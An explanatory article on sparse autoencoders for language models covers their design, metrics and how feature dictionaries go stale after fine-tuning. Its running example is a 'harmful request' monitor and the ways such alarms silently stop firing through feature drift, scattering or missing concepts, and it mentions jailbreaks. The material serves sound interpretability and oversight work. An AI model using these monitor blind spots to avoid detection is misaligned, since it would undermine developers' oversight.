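# Retraining sparse autoencoders: how to tell when a feature dictionary no longer fits its model, and what to do about it

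## What a sparse autoencoder is and what ties it to one model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that translates the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, into features that people can read. One feature might be active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, another on insecure computer code. Researchers use such features to study how a model works, and some developers use them to check models before release. An SAE learns its features from one version of one model, running on one body of text, so the features can fit badly after developers change the model or users start typing different things. Anyone who relies on the features then has to measure how badly they fit and decide whether to keep the SAE, update it, train a new one or use another method.

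### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP block, which works on one token at a time. Both blocks add their results back to the list, and this running total is called the residual stream. The numbers computed for a token at any point in the network are called activations. In Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, the residual stream holds 1,152 numbers per token and runs through 26 layers. The model's weights, which are learned during training, determine what each layer computes.

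Reading a network one neuron at a time mostly fails (neurons are the units inside an MLP). *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, and found one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, called a direction, and keeping the directions nearly perpendicular. The concepts interfere with one another a little, but the network can tolerate this because few of them are present at any one token. Superposition is still a hypothesis, and it may not cover everything. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, also describes methods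 for structure that no single direction captures.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

If superposition is roughly right, the task is to find the directions and to work out which few are in use at each token. An SAE does this with two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector of one token. The encoder turns it into $f(x)$, a much longer vector with one entry per feature, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of those entries to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining entry by that feature's direction, which is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results to get $\hat{x}$, the reconstruction. The full set of directions is the dictionary. Training lowers the average of a loss with two parts:

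$$L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x))$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. $S$ is a penalty on feature activity, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Early SAEs used the ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero, for $\sigma$ and the sum of the feature activations for $S$. This penalty increases with how strongly features activate, not just with how many are active, so the SAE learns to underestimate their strengths.

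Two later designs avoid the problem. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used TopK, which keeps the K largest encoder outputs and sets the rest to zero. Because this enforces sparsity directly, the basic loss needs only the reconstruction error. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced JumpReLU for SAEs. It gives each feature its own learned threshold $\theta$, leaves encoder outputs above the threshold unchanged, and sets those below it to zero. The penalty $S$ is the number of active features. Because that number changes only in whole steps, it provides no useful gradient for ordinary gradient descent, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues used an approximate gradient in a narrow window around each threshold. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) treats JumpReLU and BatchTopK as state of the art. BatchTopK is a variant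 of TopK that limits the total number of active features across a batch of tokens instead of for each token.

As a toy example, suppose a model's activation vectors have three numbers and the SAE has five features. The biases are zero, and each encoder row equals its feature's direction. At the token "Bridge" in "the Golden Gate Bridge", the activation vector is (4, 3, 0.2).

| Feature | Direction | Encoder output before σ | TopK, K = 2 | JumpReLU, θ = 2.8 |
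|---|---|---|---|---|
| bridges | (1, 0, 0) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| San Francisco | (0, 1, 0) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| French text | (0, 0, 1) | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| rivers | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 2.56 | 0 | 0 |
| cookery | (0, −0.6, −0.8) | −1.96 | 0 | 0 |

The decoder adds 4 times the "bridges" direction to 3 times the "San Francisco" direction and gets (4, 3, 0), for a squared error of 0.04. With the JumpReLU penalty and $\lambda$ = 0.1, the loss is 0.04 + 0.2 = 0.24. Switching on "French text" at 0.2 would make the reconstruction perfect but raise the loss to 0.30, and dropping "San Francisco" would raise it to 9.14, so the loss is lowest with just these two features on. A plain ReLU with the same encoder would have left four features on, including "rivers", and the reconstruction would have overshot to about (5.5, 3, 2.2).

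### Measuring the fit

L0 is the average number of features active on a token. If three tokens activate 2, 3 and 7 features, L0 is 4. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, and fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. A TopK SAE's L0 is fixed at K by design, whatever the model or text, but a JumpReLU SAE's L0 can change when the activations change.

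Explained variance compares the reconstruction with the crudest possible guess, which is to predict the average activation every time. *Aligned Training* (2026) gives the usual formula:

$$1 - \frac{\text{mean of } \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\text{mean of } \lVert x - \mu \rVert^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 25 from their mean, and the average squared error is 5, explained variance is 0.8 and unexplained variance is 0.2. Templeton and colleagues reached at least 0.65.

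A reconstruction can score well on this measure and still lose some small component that matters a great deal to the model's output. Splicing tests for that. The tester runs the model, replaces the real activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, lets the remaining layers run as normal, and measures the cross-entropy loss, which is lower the more probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of standard tests for SAEs, define loss recovered as

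$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal loss, $H^*$ the loss with the reconstruction spliced in, and $H_0$ the loss when the tester sets the activations to zero. With losses of 2.0, 2.4 and 10, loss recovered is 7.6 / 8, or 95%.

That percentage overstates the SAE's quality, because zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. An SAE with 16 million features that Gao and colleagues trained on OpenAI's GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss, yet with the SAE spliced in, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about 10% of its compute. The plain increase in loss (0.4 in the example above) is harder to misread. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) use it as a main measure of fidelity for *Gemma Scope 2*, a free collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, and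 measure it over 2,048 text sequences of 1,024 tokens each.

None of these numbers measures whether the features are meaningful. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE of unlimited size could give every possible activation its own feature. It would reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of 1 but be uninformative. Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 SAEs and found that gains on the standard metrics did not reliably carry over to practical tasks.

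### How features get their labels

The directions that training produces have numbers but no names. To name one, researchers collect the texts that activate it most and look for what they have in common. Templeton and colleagues drew their examples from the top 20 texts for each feature, which let them describe feature 31,164,353 of their largest SAE as the Golden Gate Bridge.

Dictionaries now have too many entries for people to read, so a language model usually interprets them. McDougall and colleagues show the model some texts that activate a feature and some that do not, and ask for an explanation of the feature. They then give it that explanation with a shuffled list of texts and ask it to pick out the ones that activate the feature. SAEBench uses the accuracy of such guesses as the feature's interpretability score.

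The score can be misleading. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet an earlier method gave a high score to the much broader explanation "stop". Rajamanoharan and colleagues used their own automated method to score an SAE with random weights. It scored much lower than the trained SAEs but clearly above zero.

A feature also looks more specific than it is if you examine only the texts that activate it most strongly. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script. When its activation was above 5, 98% of the tokens were Arabic, but when it was barely active, only 25% were. It was also inactive on some instances of the common prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature was active. An inactive feature therefore does not prove that the concept is absent, so an alarm built on that feature can miss the concept. Lamsiyah and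 colleagues treat a label as a hypothesis about when a feature is active or what it does to the output. The evidence for the hypothesis comes from one model and one set of texts, and the label does not update automatically when either changes.

### What people build on features

A monitor tracks chosen features while the model runs and sends an alert when they become active. It can apply a threshold to a single feature or use a sparse probe, a linear classifier that takes a few features as input. The main alternative is a dense probe, a linear classifier on the whole activation vector, which doesn't need an SAE.

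Steering changes the model's behaviour by turning features up or down. The cleanest method adds only the difference between the new and the old feature values to the real activation:

$$x' = x + W_{\text{dec}}(f' - f)$$

This leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in place, so the damage from an imperfect reconstruction is not confused with the effect of the edit. When Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic feature to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text, which is good evidence that the model was using that direction. However, SAE features are not always the best way to control a model. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a benchmark for controlling the language in which Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers. Directions computed directly from the activations scored 84.5, and the SAE version scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, so the SAE may not account for the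 whole gap.

Auditors use features to look for problems that nobody has specified in advance. Anthropic used SAE features, among other tools, to investigate model behaviour in the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. For a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, the company trained an SAE on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of its methods. The features had labels such as "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". Anthropic trained this SAE on a single snapshot of the model, taken during post-training (the training that follows the initial pass over large amounts of text).

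### What a dictionary depends on

A dictionary depends on the model's weights, the layer, the text run through the model to train the SAE, and the SAE's size and random seed.

Whoever trains an SAE chooses its layer, size and random seed beforehand, and these stay fixed. McDougall and colleagues trained separate SAEs at three points in every layer of five Gemma 3 models, in several sizes, with further versions for the chat models. Size determines how fine the dictionary is, but a large SAE may not use all its features. In Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE, 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The seed matters too. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) explains that two SAEs trained on the same model and data can end up with different features.

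Which concepts an SAE learns depends on how often they appear in its training text. Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept is in the text, the larger the dictionary must be to include a feature for it. If users start sending material that was scarce in the training text, the dictionary may lack features for concepts that the model represents well.

Weights change whenever developers train a model further. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it keeps the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added alongside them.

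In the toy example, suppose that fine-tuning moves the activation at "Bridge" from (4, 3, 0.2) to (4, 2.7, 0.6). The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.995, where 1 means they point in the same direction. But the encoder output is now 2.7 for "San Francisco" and 2.88 for "rivers", so both TopK and JumpReLU turn off "San Francisco" and turn on "rivers". The cosine similarity between the old and new feature vectors is only 0.65, and the squared error rises from 0.04 to about 13.

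Real models show the same pattern. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on 2,000 examples of a reasoning task and applied the old SAE unchanged. At layer 22, the raw activations kept a similarity of 0.960 to the originals, while the similarity of the features fell to 0.557. This drop could mean that the model now represents the text differently or that the old dictionary no longer describes the model's representation well, and the two call for different responses. The question of retraining arises when the weights or the text change while people are still using the SAE.

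## The ways a dictionary goes stale

Suppose a company wants to know when users ask its chat assistant for harmful help. Its engineers train an SAE on the current model, find a feature that is active on such requests, and label it "harmful request". They set an alarm to go off whenever the feature's activation passes a threshold. Months later, the company fine-tunes the model but keeps the old SAE, label and threshold. Research offers little guidance on whether the alarm still works. According to *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), earlier studies usually tested a monitor only on the model it was designed for.

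A dictionary can go stale in four ways. It may reconstruct the new activations poorly. A feature may keep its direction but become active on different inputs (feature drift). The model may represent a concept that the dictionary has no feature for. Information that one feature used to carry may also become spread across many.

### Poor reconstruction

*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports an extreme case of poor reconstruction in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. After standard fine-tuning, the fraction of variance that the old dictionary left unexplained rose above 1, which means that always predicting the mean activation would have been more accurate.

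The company's alarm can still work when reconstruction is poor, because it uses only one encoder output. In the toy example of the Golden Gate Bridge, suppose fine-tuning moves the activation from (4, 3, 0.2) to (4, 3, −0.5). "Bridges" and "San Francisco" keep their values and no other feature switches on, but the squared error rises from 0.04 to 0.25. Something similar may happen in real models. In the 2024 study *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, an SAE trained on Google's Gemma-2b did badly on a fine-tuned version by almost every overall measure, but comparisons of individual features suggested that some of them still worked.

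The larger error matters more for auditing than for this alarm. The features miss a growing part of the activation, and an auditor who reads only the features will not see that part.

### Features that activate on different inputs

After fine-tuning, a model may still use a feature's direction but on different inputs, which makes the feature's old label misleading. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) found features that responded to harmful requests in a chat model but stayed largely inactive on the same requests in its base model, while reconstruction got only 7–9% worse. Reconstruction can remain nearly as accurate after this kind of change because the dictionary already contains the directions that the model is reusing.

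Drift can change how strongly a feature activates or what it means. Suppose an alarm fires when a feature exceeds 5, and the feature used to reach 6 to 8 on harmful requests and at most 2 on others. If fine-tuning halves all these values, the alarm never fires, but the feature still separates the two groups, and lowering the threshold to 2 fixes the alarm. If the feature instead becomes active on every medical question, no threshold will help. The engineers then need a new label for that feature and a different feature for the alarm.

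A change in a frozen dictionary's features does not always mean that the model represents something different. Chopra reads such changes that way, reasoning that the SAE's weights stayed fixed and so any difference must come from the model. It must, but as the "Bridge" example showed, a slight shift in the model's activations can switch features on or off. Some of the features that Chopra identified as disrupted had no evident connection to the fine-tuning task. An alarm on one of these could start or stop going off even though the company had never meant to change the behaviour it tracks.

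### Concepts without a feature

The model may also represent something the dictionary leaves out. Fine-tuning could teach the assistant a new distinction, such as which security questions the company allows it to answer. Or users could start sending a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safety training).

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for Templeton and colleagues' observation that rarer concepts need larger dictionaries. The paper assumes that a model forms each activation by combining a few features from a large, fixed set. Under that assumption and some conditions on the data, a well-trained dictionary of limited size recovers the features that are most common in its training text. Harmful requests to an assistant are rare in ordinary web text, so a dictionary trained on web text may lack features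 for them.

A dictionary can fit its model poorly even when nobody has changed the model. The 2024 case study *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* examined SAEs trained on a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, using web text. A few readable features from these SAEs were not enough to rebuild the model's refusal direction, a direction in the activations that controls whether it declines a request. The closest single feature was too broad and steered the model less well than the refusal direction itself.

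A concept missing from the dictionary may barely lower the reconstruction score. Suppose the activations have a total variance of 25, and a concept adds a vector of length 5 on one token in a thousand. The concept then accounts for about 0.025 of that 25, so a dictionary that misses it entirely loses about 0.1 percentage points of explained variance.

### Information scattered over many features

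In the remaining case, the dictionary still captures the information but spreads it across several features. The company's one-feature alarm fails, but a probe that reads all the features would still work.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes two ways SAEs scatter information. In feature splitting, a general feature for punctuation breaks into separate features for commas, periods and question marks. In feature absorption, the general feature remains but no longer responds to some of the cases it should cover. For example, a feature for numerical quantities may stop responding to dates once the dictionary has a separate feature for dates. Splitting often gets worse as dictionaries get larger, so the company could cause it by training a bigger SAE for the new model. A "harmful request" feature might split into separate features for weapons,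 drugs and fraud, and an alarm on the weapons feature alone would miss requests about drugs or fraud.

Some concepts are spread across many features from the start. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind built almost exactly the monitor in this example, on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They tried to detect harmful intent in prompts, including harmful prompts disguised by jailbreaks and harmless ones that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. A probe on one feature could not fit even the training examples. A probe on about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on new datasets and jailbreaks, where dense probes on the raw activations were nearly perfect. An engineer who saw this result only after an update might blame the update, so the test has to be run on the old model too.

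Smith and colleagues also found that dense probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction did worse on the new prompts than dense probes trained on the real activations. The probes trained on the reconstruction could use everything the dictionary had captured, so scattering cannot explain their worse performance. The dictionary was probably discarding some of the relevant information as well.

### How the failures combine

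With a frozen dictionary, scattering always involves drift. If the "harmful request" feature used to activate on all harmful requests and now activates on a third of them, the set of inputs that activate it has changed. Drift can also happen without scattering, when a feature takes on a new meaning. Drift in the strict sense doesn't apply to a newly trained dictionary, because its directions are new, but its information can still be more scattered than in the old one.

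If a dictionary has no feature for a common, strong concept, reconstruction will be poor. A missing concept can also look like one scattered across many features, because features that point in roughly similar directions will each pick up a little of it. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* leaves open whether the dictionary lacked the concepts relevant to refusal or had "shattered" them across many features.

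### The staleness penalty

*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai et al., 2026) gives a simple mathematical account of why an old dictionary reconstructs a changed model badly, alongside an experiment that trained models on their own output for five generations. The account uses a linear autoencoder in place of the SAE, with no thresholds, no sparsity penalty and fewer features than the activation has dimensions.

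Let $h$ be an activation vector with the average subtracted, and let $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[hh^\top]$ be the covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary in each direction. The dictionary $W$ has $k$ directions of length 1, all perpendicular to one another. The encoder computes $W^\top h$ and the decoder multiplies the result by $W$, so the reconstruction is $Ph$ with $P = WW^\top$. The matrix $P$ is a projection: it keeps the part of $h$ that lies in the dictionary's subspace (a line for one feature, a plane for two) and drops the rest. The average squared error is

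$$\mathbb{E}\lVert h - Ph\rVert^2 = \text{tr}[(I-P)\Sigma]$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Because $I-P$ is also a projection, the squared length of $(I-P)h$ equals $h^\top(I-P)h$, and averaging this over all activations gives the trace in the formula. So the loss is the variance in the directions the dictionary misses.

The loss is lowest when the dictionary covers the $k$ perpendicular directions with the most variance, which are the directions principal component analysis (PCA) would find. If $\lambda_1 \geq \lambda_2 \geq \dots \geq \lambda_d$ are the variances along the $d$ principal directions, the lowest possible loss is $\lambda_{k+1} + \dots + \lambda_d$.

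Now the model changes, and the covariance becomes $\Sigma_{\text{new}}$. A frozen dictionary still uses $P_{\text{old}}$, while the best dictionary for the new model uses $P_{\text{new}}$. Gupte and colleagues define the staleness penalty as the difference between their losses on the new activations:

$$S = \text{tr}[(I-P_{\text{old}})\Sigma_{\text{new}}] - \text{tr}[(I-P_{\text{new}})\Sigma_{\text{new}}] = \text{tr}[(P_{\text{new}}-P_{\text{old}})\Sigma_{\text{new}}]$$

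The penalty is never negative, because no dictionary of the same size has a lower loss than $P_{\text{new}}$. The frozen dictionary's loss is therefore the best new dictionary's loss plus $S$, and updating the dictionary can reduce only $S$.

The size of $S$ depends on the angle between the old and new subspaces. For each principal direction $u_i$ of the new activations, let $a_i = u_i^\top P_{\text{old}}\,u_i$ be the share of that direction which the old dictionary captures. Each share lies between 0 and 1, and they add up to $k$. Whatever the old dictionary fails to capture of the top $k$ directions, it must therefore capture of the others. Call that amount $s$. It equals the sum of the squared sines of the angles between the two subspaces. Each unit of $s$ swaps a direction with variance of at least $\lambda_k$ for one with variance of at most $\lambda_{k+1}$, and no swap can cost more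 than the whole range of variances, so

$$(\lambda_k - \lambda_{k+1})\,s \;\leq\; S \;\leq\; (\lambda_1 - \lambda_d)\,s$$

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose each activation has two dimensions, with variance 4 along the main axis and 1 perpendicular to it. A dictionary with a single feature along the main axis captures 4 of the total variance of 5, so its explained variance is 80%.

Fine-tuning then turns the main axis by 30 degrees and leaves the two variances unchanged. The variance along the old feature's direction is 4 × cos² 30° + 1 × sin² 30° = 3.25. A new dictionary would capture 4, so the penalty is 0.75 and explained variance has fallen to 65%. With two dimensions and one feature, both bounds also equal (4 − 1) × sin² 30° = 3 × 0.25 = 0.75.

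If the variances grow but the axes stay fixed, the penalty is zero, because the old direction is still the best one for the new activations. The table compares the turned axis with two kinds of growth.

| Change to the activations | New variances | Explained by the old dictionary | Explained by the best new dictionary | Penalty S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 and 1 | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| main axis turns 30° | 4 and 1 | 65% | 80% | 0.75 |
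| both variances double | 8 and 2 | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| both variances grow by 3 | 7 and 4 | 64% | 64% | 0 |

The turned axis and the added variance lower the old dictionary's explained variance by almost the same amount. A new dictionary of the same size recovers all of the loss from the turned axis but none of the loss from the added variance, which makes the activations harder to summarise with one feature. A drop in explained variance is therefore not enough to show that retraining would help. Showing that requires comparing the old dictionary with one fitted to the new activations.

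Growth in variance can still set off a false alarm. Gupte and colleagues point out that it pushes more activations past any fixed threshold, which raises L0 even though the dictionary's directions are as good as before. If the activations in the example are normally distributed and the threshold is ±3, raising the variance along the feature from 4 to 7 raises the share of tokens past the threshold from 13% to 26%. The alarm would go off about twice as often, even though the staleness penalty is zero.

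Small rotations do little damage at first. In this example, the damage is 0.09 after a turn of 10 degrees, but 0.75 after three such turns in the same direction, more than eight times as much. A company that measured the damage after one update and multiplied by three would badly underestimate the total.

The angle alone can also mislead. If the two variances were 4 and 3.9, a slight change in the activations could reverse their order and turn the main axis by 90 degrees, but the old dictionary would lose only about 0.1. Gupte and colleagues note that the closer the variances on either side of the dictionary's cut-off are, the further a given change can move the subspace.

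### Why good reconstruction does not protect single features

The staleness penalty concerns the subspace as a whole. Gupte and colleagues use a second argument to show that individual features can change completely while the subspace, and so the reconstruction, stays the same. Let $Q$ be any orthogonal matrix, meaning one that rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths, and replace the dictionary $W$ with $W' = WQ$. Then

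$$W'W'^\top = WQQ^\top W^\top = WW^\top$$

because $QQ^\top$ is the identity. Both dictionaries give the same reconstruction of every activation, but the feature values change from $z$ to $z' = Q^\top z$.

Suppose the company's old dictionary had one feature for harmful requests and another for chemistry, and the new dictionary has the same two directions rotated by 45 degrees.

| Prompt | Old feature "harmful" | Old feature "chemistry" | New feature A | New feature B |
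|---|---|---|---|---|
| harmless, about cooking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| harmless, about chemistry | 0 | 4 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| harmful, about fraud | 4 | 0 | 2.83 | −2.83 |
| harmful, about chemistry | 4 | 4 | 5.66 | 0 |

The old "harmful" feature separates the four prompts perfectly. Feature A has the same value for the harmless chemistry question and the fraud request, and feature B has the same value for the cooking question and the harmful chemistry request, so an alarm that reads only A or only B can't classify all four correctly. A probe that reads both can recover the old "harmful" value exactly by subtracting B from A and dividing by √2. More generally, any linear probe with weights $a$ on the full set of old features has an exact equivalent with weights $Q^\top a$ on the new ones.

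Gupte and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they adapted an old SAE to changed versions of Pythia-160M, a small research model. Reconstruction largely recovered, but probes that used only a few features still performed worse. Rotation can cause this pattern, but that doesn't mean it did here, and the pattern was much less consistent in Gemma 2 2B.

### What the linear model leaves out

A real SAE cannot rotate its features so freely. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains that rotation leaves the PCA loss unchanged but generally destroys sparsity. In the small example in the table above, the old dictionary averages 1 nonzero feature per prompt and the rotated one averages 1.25, so a sparsity penalty would favour the old one. The rotated dictionary also needs a negative value, which ReLU and JumpReLU do not allow.

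The evidence is mixed on how firmly sparsity fixes the features in practice. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on five different bodies of text, using embeddings that represent each whole text as one vector. Any two of these SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their features, while PCA directions mostly had no matches. But *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that SAEs with 131,000 features shared just 30% of them when trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with the same text and only the random seed changed. One possible reason is that some concepts form curves or surfaces instead of single directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) argues that several sets of features can then cover the same concept equally well. A company that retrains its SAE may therefore find that its "harmful request" feature has no clear match in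 the new one, even if the model has barely changed.

A more serious limit of the staleness penalty is that it measures only how far the activations have moved out of the dictionary's subspace. An SAE usually has many more features than the activation has dimensions, and if those features span the whole space, the penalty is zero however the activations move. This is true of the toy SAE, which has five features in three dimensions. Yet its error rose sharply when fine-tuning shifted the activation at "Bridge", because the encoder switched on "rivers" instead of "San Francisco". A real dictionary can go stale through its thresholds and its choice of features, which the linear model doesn't include.

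Gupte and colleagues present the model as a simplified stand-in for an SAE and do not use it to predict the size of the damage. The model also does not explain why some layers change more than others, although the late layer changed far more than the early one in their Gemma experiments.

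## Testing whether the old dictionary still reconstructs the activations

The simplest check for staleness is to run the old SAE, unchanged, on the new model and measure how well it reconstructs the activations. This needs no labelled examples and, in its basic form, no training. It detects poor reconstruction but may not detect drift, missing concepts or scattered information.

### Running the test

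The company with the "harmful request" alarm could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a fixed set of texts that the SAE did not see in training.
2. Run the old model on them and record explained variance, L0 and loss recovered, along with the plain increase in loss. These are the baseline.
3. Run the new model on the same texts with the same SAE and record the same numbers.
4. Repeat this at several layers.
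5. Compute every number twice, with and without the few tokens whose activations are extremely large.

The texts should be of similar length each time the test is run. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024), which presents a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, reports that reconstruction error is close to zero at the start of a text and rises over the following tokens. Short chat messages can therefore have lower error than long documents even if the dictionary fits both equally well.

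Testing the old SAE unchanged includes keeping any constant by which its developers scaled the activations, rather than recalculating it for the new model. Lieberum and colleagues tried rescaling a chat model's activations to the base model's average size and found no benefit. Each SAE used fewer features, and reconstruction at a given L0 became very slightly worse.

Testing several layers matters because the damage can be limited to some layers. In the Gemma experiment by Gupte and colleagues, the frozen dictionary held up well at layer 5 but got steadily worse at layer 19, so a test at layer 5 alone would have missed the problem.

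L0 can rise or fall when a dictionary stops fitting. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied a frozen SAE to versions of Gemma 3 1B with some weights set to zero. Removing the smallest half of the weights raised unexplained variance from 1.1% to 7.7%, while L0 fell from 11.4 to 4.5. Many features had probably stopped activating, so L0 fell even though the fit got worse, although a low L0 is usually desirable. L0 can also rise, as in the Mistral example below.

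### Changing one thing at a time

If the company updates its model while its users start asking different questions, either change could explain a worse score. Testing each model on each set of texts separates them. Suppose explained variance comes out like this:

| | Old texts | New texts |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 70% | 64% |
| New model | 66% | 52% |

Reconstruction quality falls by 6 points with only the new texts, by 4 with only the new model, and by 18 with both. The separate drops add up to 10, so the other 8 points appear only when the two changes are combined, perhaps because fine-tuning changed the model mainly on the kind of text that users now send. Galichin and colleagues use a similar comparison to split the extra error into a part due to the data and a part due to the model.

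The texts in each column must be identical for both models. If the new texts include replies that the new model wrote, the engineers should run the old model over those same replies rather than let it write its own.

### A ceiling and a control

To find out whether retraining would help, the engineers also need a ceiling, which is the score of an SAE trained on the new model at the same layer and with the same number of features. The two SAEs should also have a similar L0, since activating more features at once generally makes reconstruction easier. To account for this, Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at several levels of sparsity and compared curves of error against L0.

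Any further training changes a model somewhat, so a drop in reconstruction quality after safety training isn't necessarily caused by the content of that training. To check, the company would train a second copy of the old model, as a control, for the same number of steps on the same amount of ordinary text, then run the frozen SAE on both the control and the safety-trained model.

Gupte and colleagues used this design at every generation. One line of models trained on text from its predecessor, and a matched line trained on real text. For a metric $m$ where higher is better, such as explained variance, they define the damage as

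$$\text{damage} = m(\text{control model}) - m(\text{changed model})$$

and reverse the sign where lower is better. The control turned out to matter. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 23.2 to about 30 in the Pythia control line, even though that line saw only real text. A comparison with the original model would have blamed this change on the model-written text too. The frozen dictionary still did worse on the line trained on model-written text, and the gap grew over the generations. Each line was a single training run, however, so the experiment can't show how much the result would vary between runs.

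A company can skip the control if it only wants to know whether its dictionary still fits. The control is useful for predicting which future updates will make the fit worse.

### A worked example on Mistral-7B

The first careful study of transfer between a base model and its chat version, from 2024, used the open model Mistral-7B. The researchers trained one SAE on the base model and another on the chat model, both at the middle of the network, with about 131,000 features each and text from the Pile, a large mixed collection. They then ran each SAE on both models, leaving out tokens with extremely large activations.

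| SAE trained on | Model tested | L0 | Explained variance | Loss recovered | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| base | base | 95 | 68.1% | 98.71% | 0.12 |
| base | chat | 126 | 60.9% | 98.85% | 0.10 |
| chat | chat | 101 | 69.2% | 99.01% | 0.08 |
| chat | base | 72 | 52.6% | 96.82% | 0.28 |

On the chat model, the ceiling is 69.2% and the base SAE falls 8.3 points short. The base SAE also activates 25% more features than the chat SAE, so the gap would probably be wider at equal L0. Yet the two SAEs recover almost the same share of the loss, and the base SAE recovers slightly more on the chat model than on the base model it was trained on.

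The metrics disagree because explained variance depends only on the size of the errors, while the loss depends only on how they change the model's next-token predictions on the test text. Lieberum and colleagues found the same disagreement when they ran SAEs on 1,024 replies from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Base SAEs increased the loss only slightly more than chat SAEs did, but they did worse by a wider margin on unexplained variance. The researchers suggest this is because fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses old features, and adds some chat-specific ones that have little effect on next-token prediction.

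If that is right, a good loss score should not reassure the company much, because the difference between a harmful request and a harmless one could be the kind of chat-specific information that barely affects the prediction of ordinary text. The lower explained variance is a reason to look further, but it doesn't show whether the part the dictionary fails to reconstruct has anything to do with harm.

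Loss is even harder to interpret on the user's side of a conversation. When the researchers spliced the Mistral chat SAE into its own model on user prompts, the loss fell from 3.25 to 3.17, so loss recovered exceeded 100%. Lieberum and colleagues also saw base SAEs reduce the loss on user prompts in some cases. They point out that chat training teaches a model to write replies, not to predict what users type. A base SAE's reconstruction may undo part of that training and so improve the model's predictions. For chat models, measuring loss only on replies is safer.

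The Mistral researchers also tested replies to about 50 instructions. The base SAE explained 49.7% of the variance and the chat SAE 54.4%, a smaller gap than on the Pile. The smaller gap doesn't show that the base dictionary fits chat better, because the chat SAE had also trained only on the Pile, and an SAE trained on replies could probably explain more than 54.4%. A useful estimate of the highest achievable score requires an SAE trained on the new model's activations on the new text.

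Transfer in the other direction was weaker. On the base model, the chat SAE explained 52.6% of the variance, compared with 68.1% for the base SAE, and increased the loss by more than twice as much. This matters to anyone who trains an SAE on the current model and uses it to examine earlier versions, for example to find out when a behaviour first appeared. The pattern reversed in the small model Qwen1.5 0.5B, where the base SAE fell 17 points short on the chat model and the chat SAE fell only 4.5 points short on the base model.

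### Rare tokens with huge activations

The Mistral table leaves out about 0.2% of tokens. With those tokens included, the base SAE's explained variance on the chat model drops from 60.9% to 32.2%, and its average squared error rises from 1,327 to 724,350.

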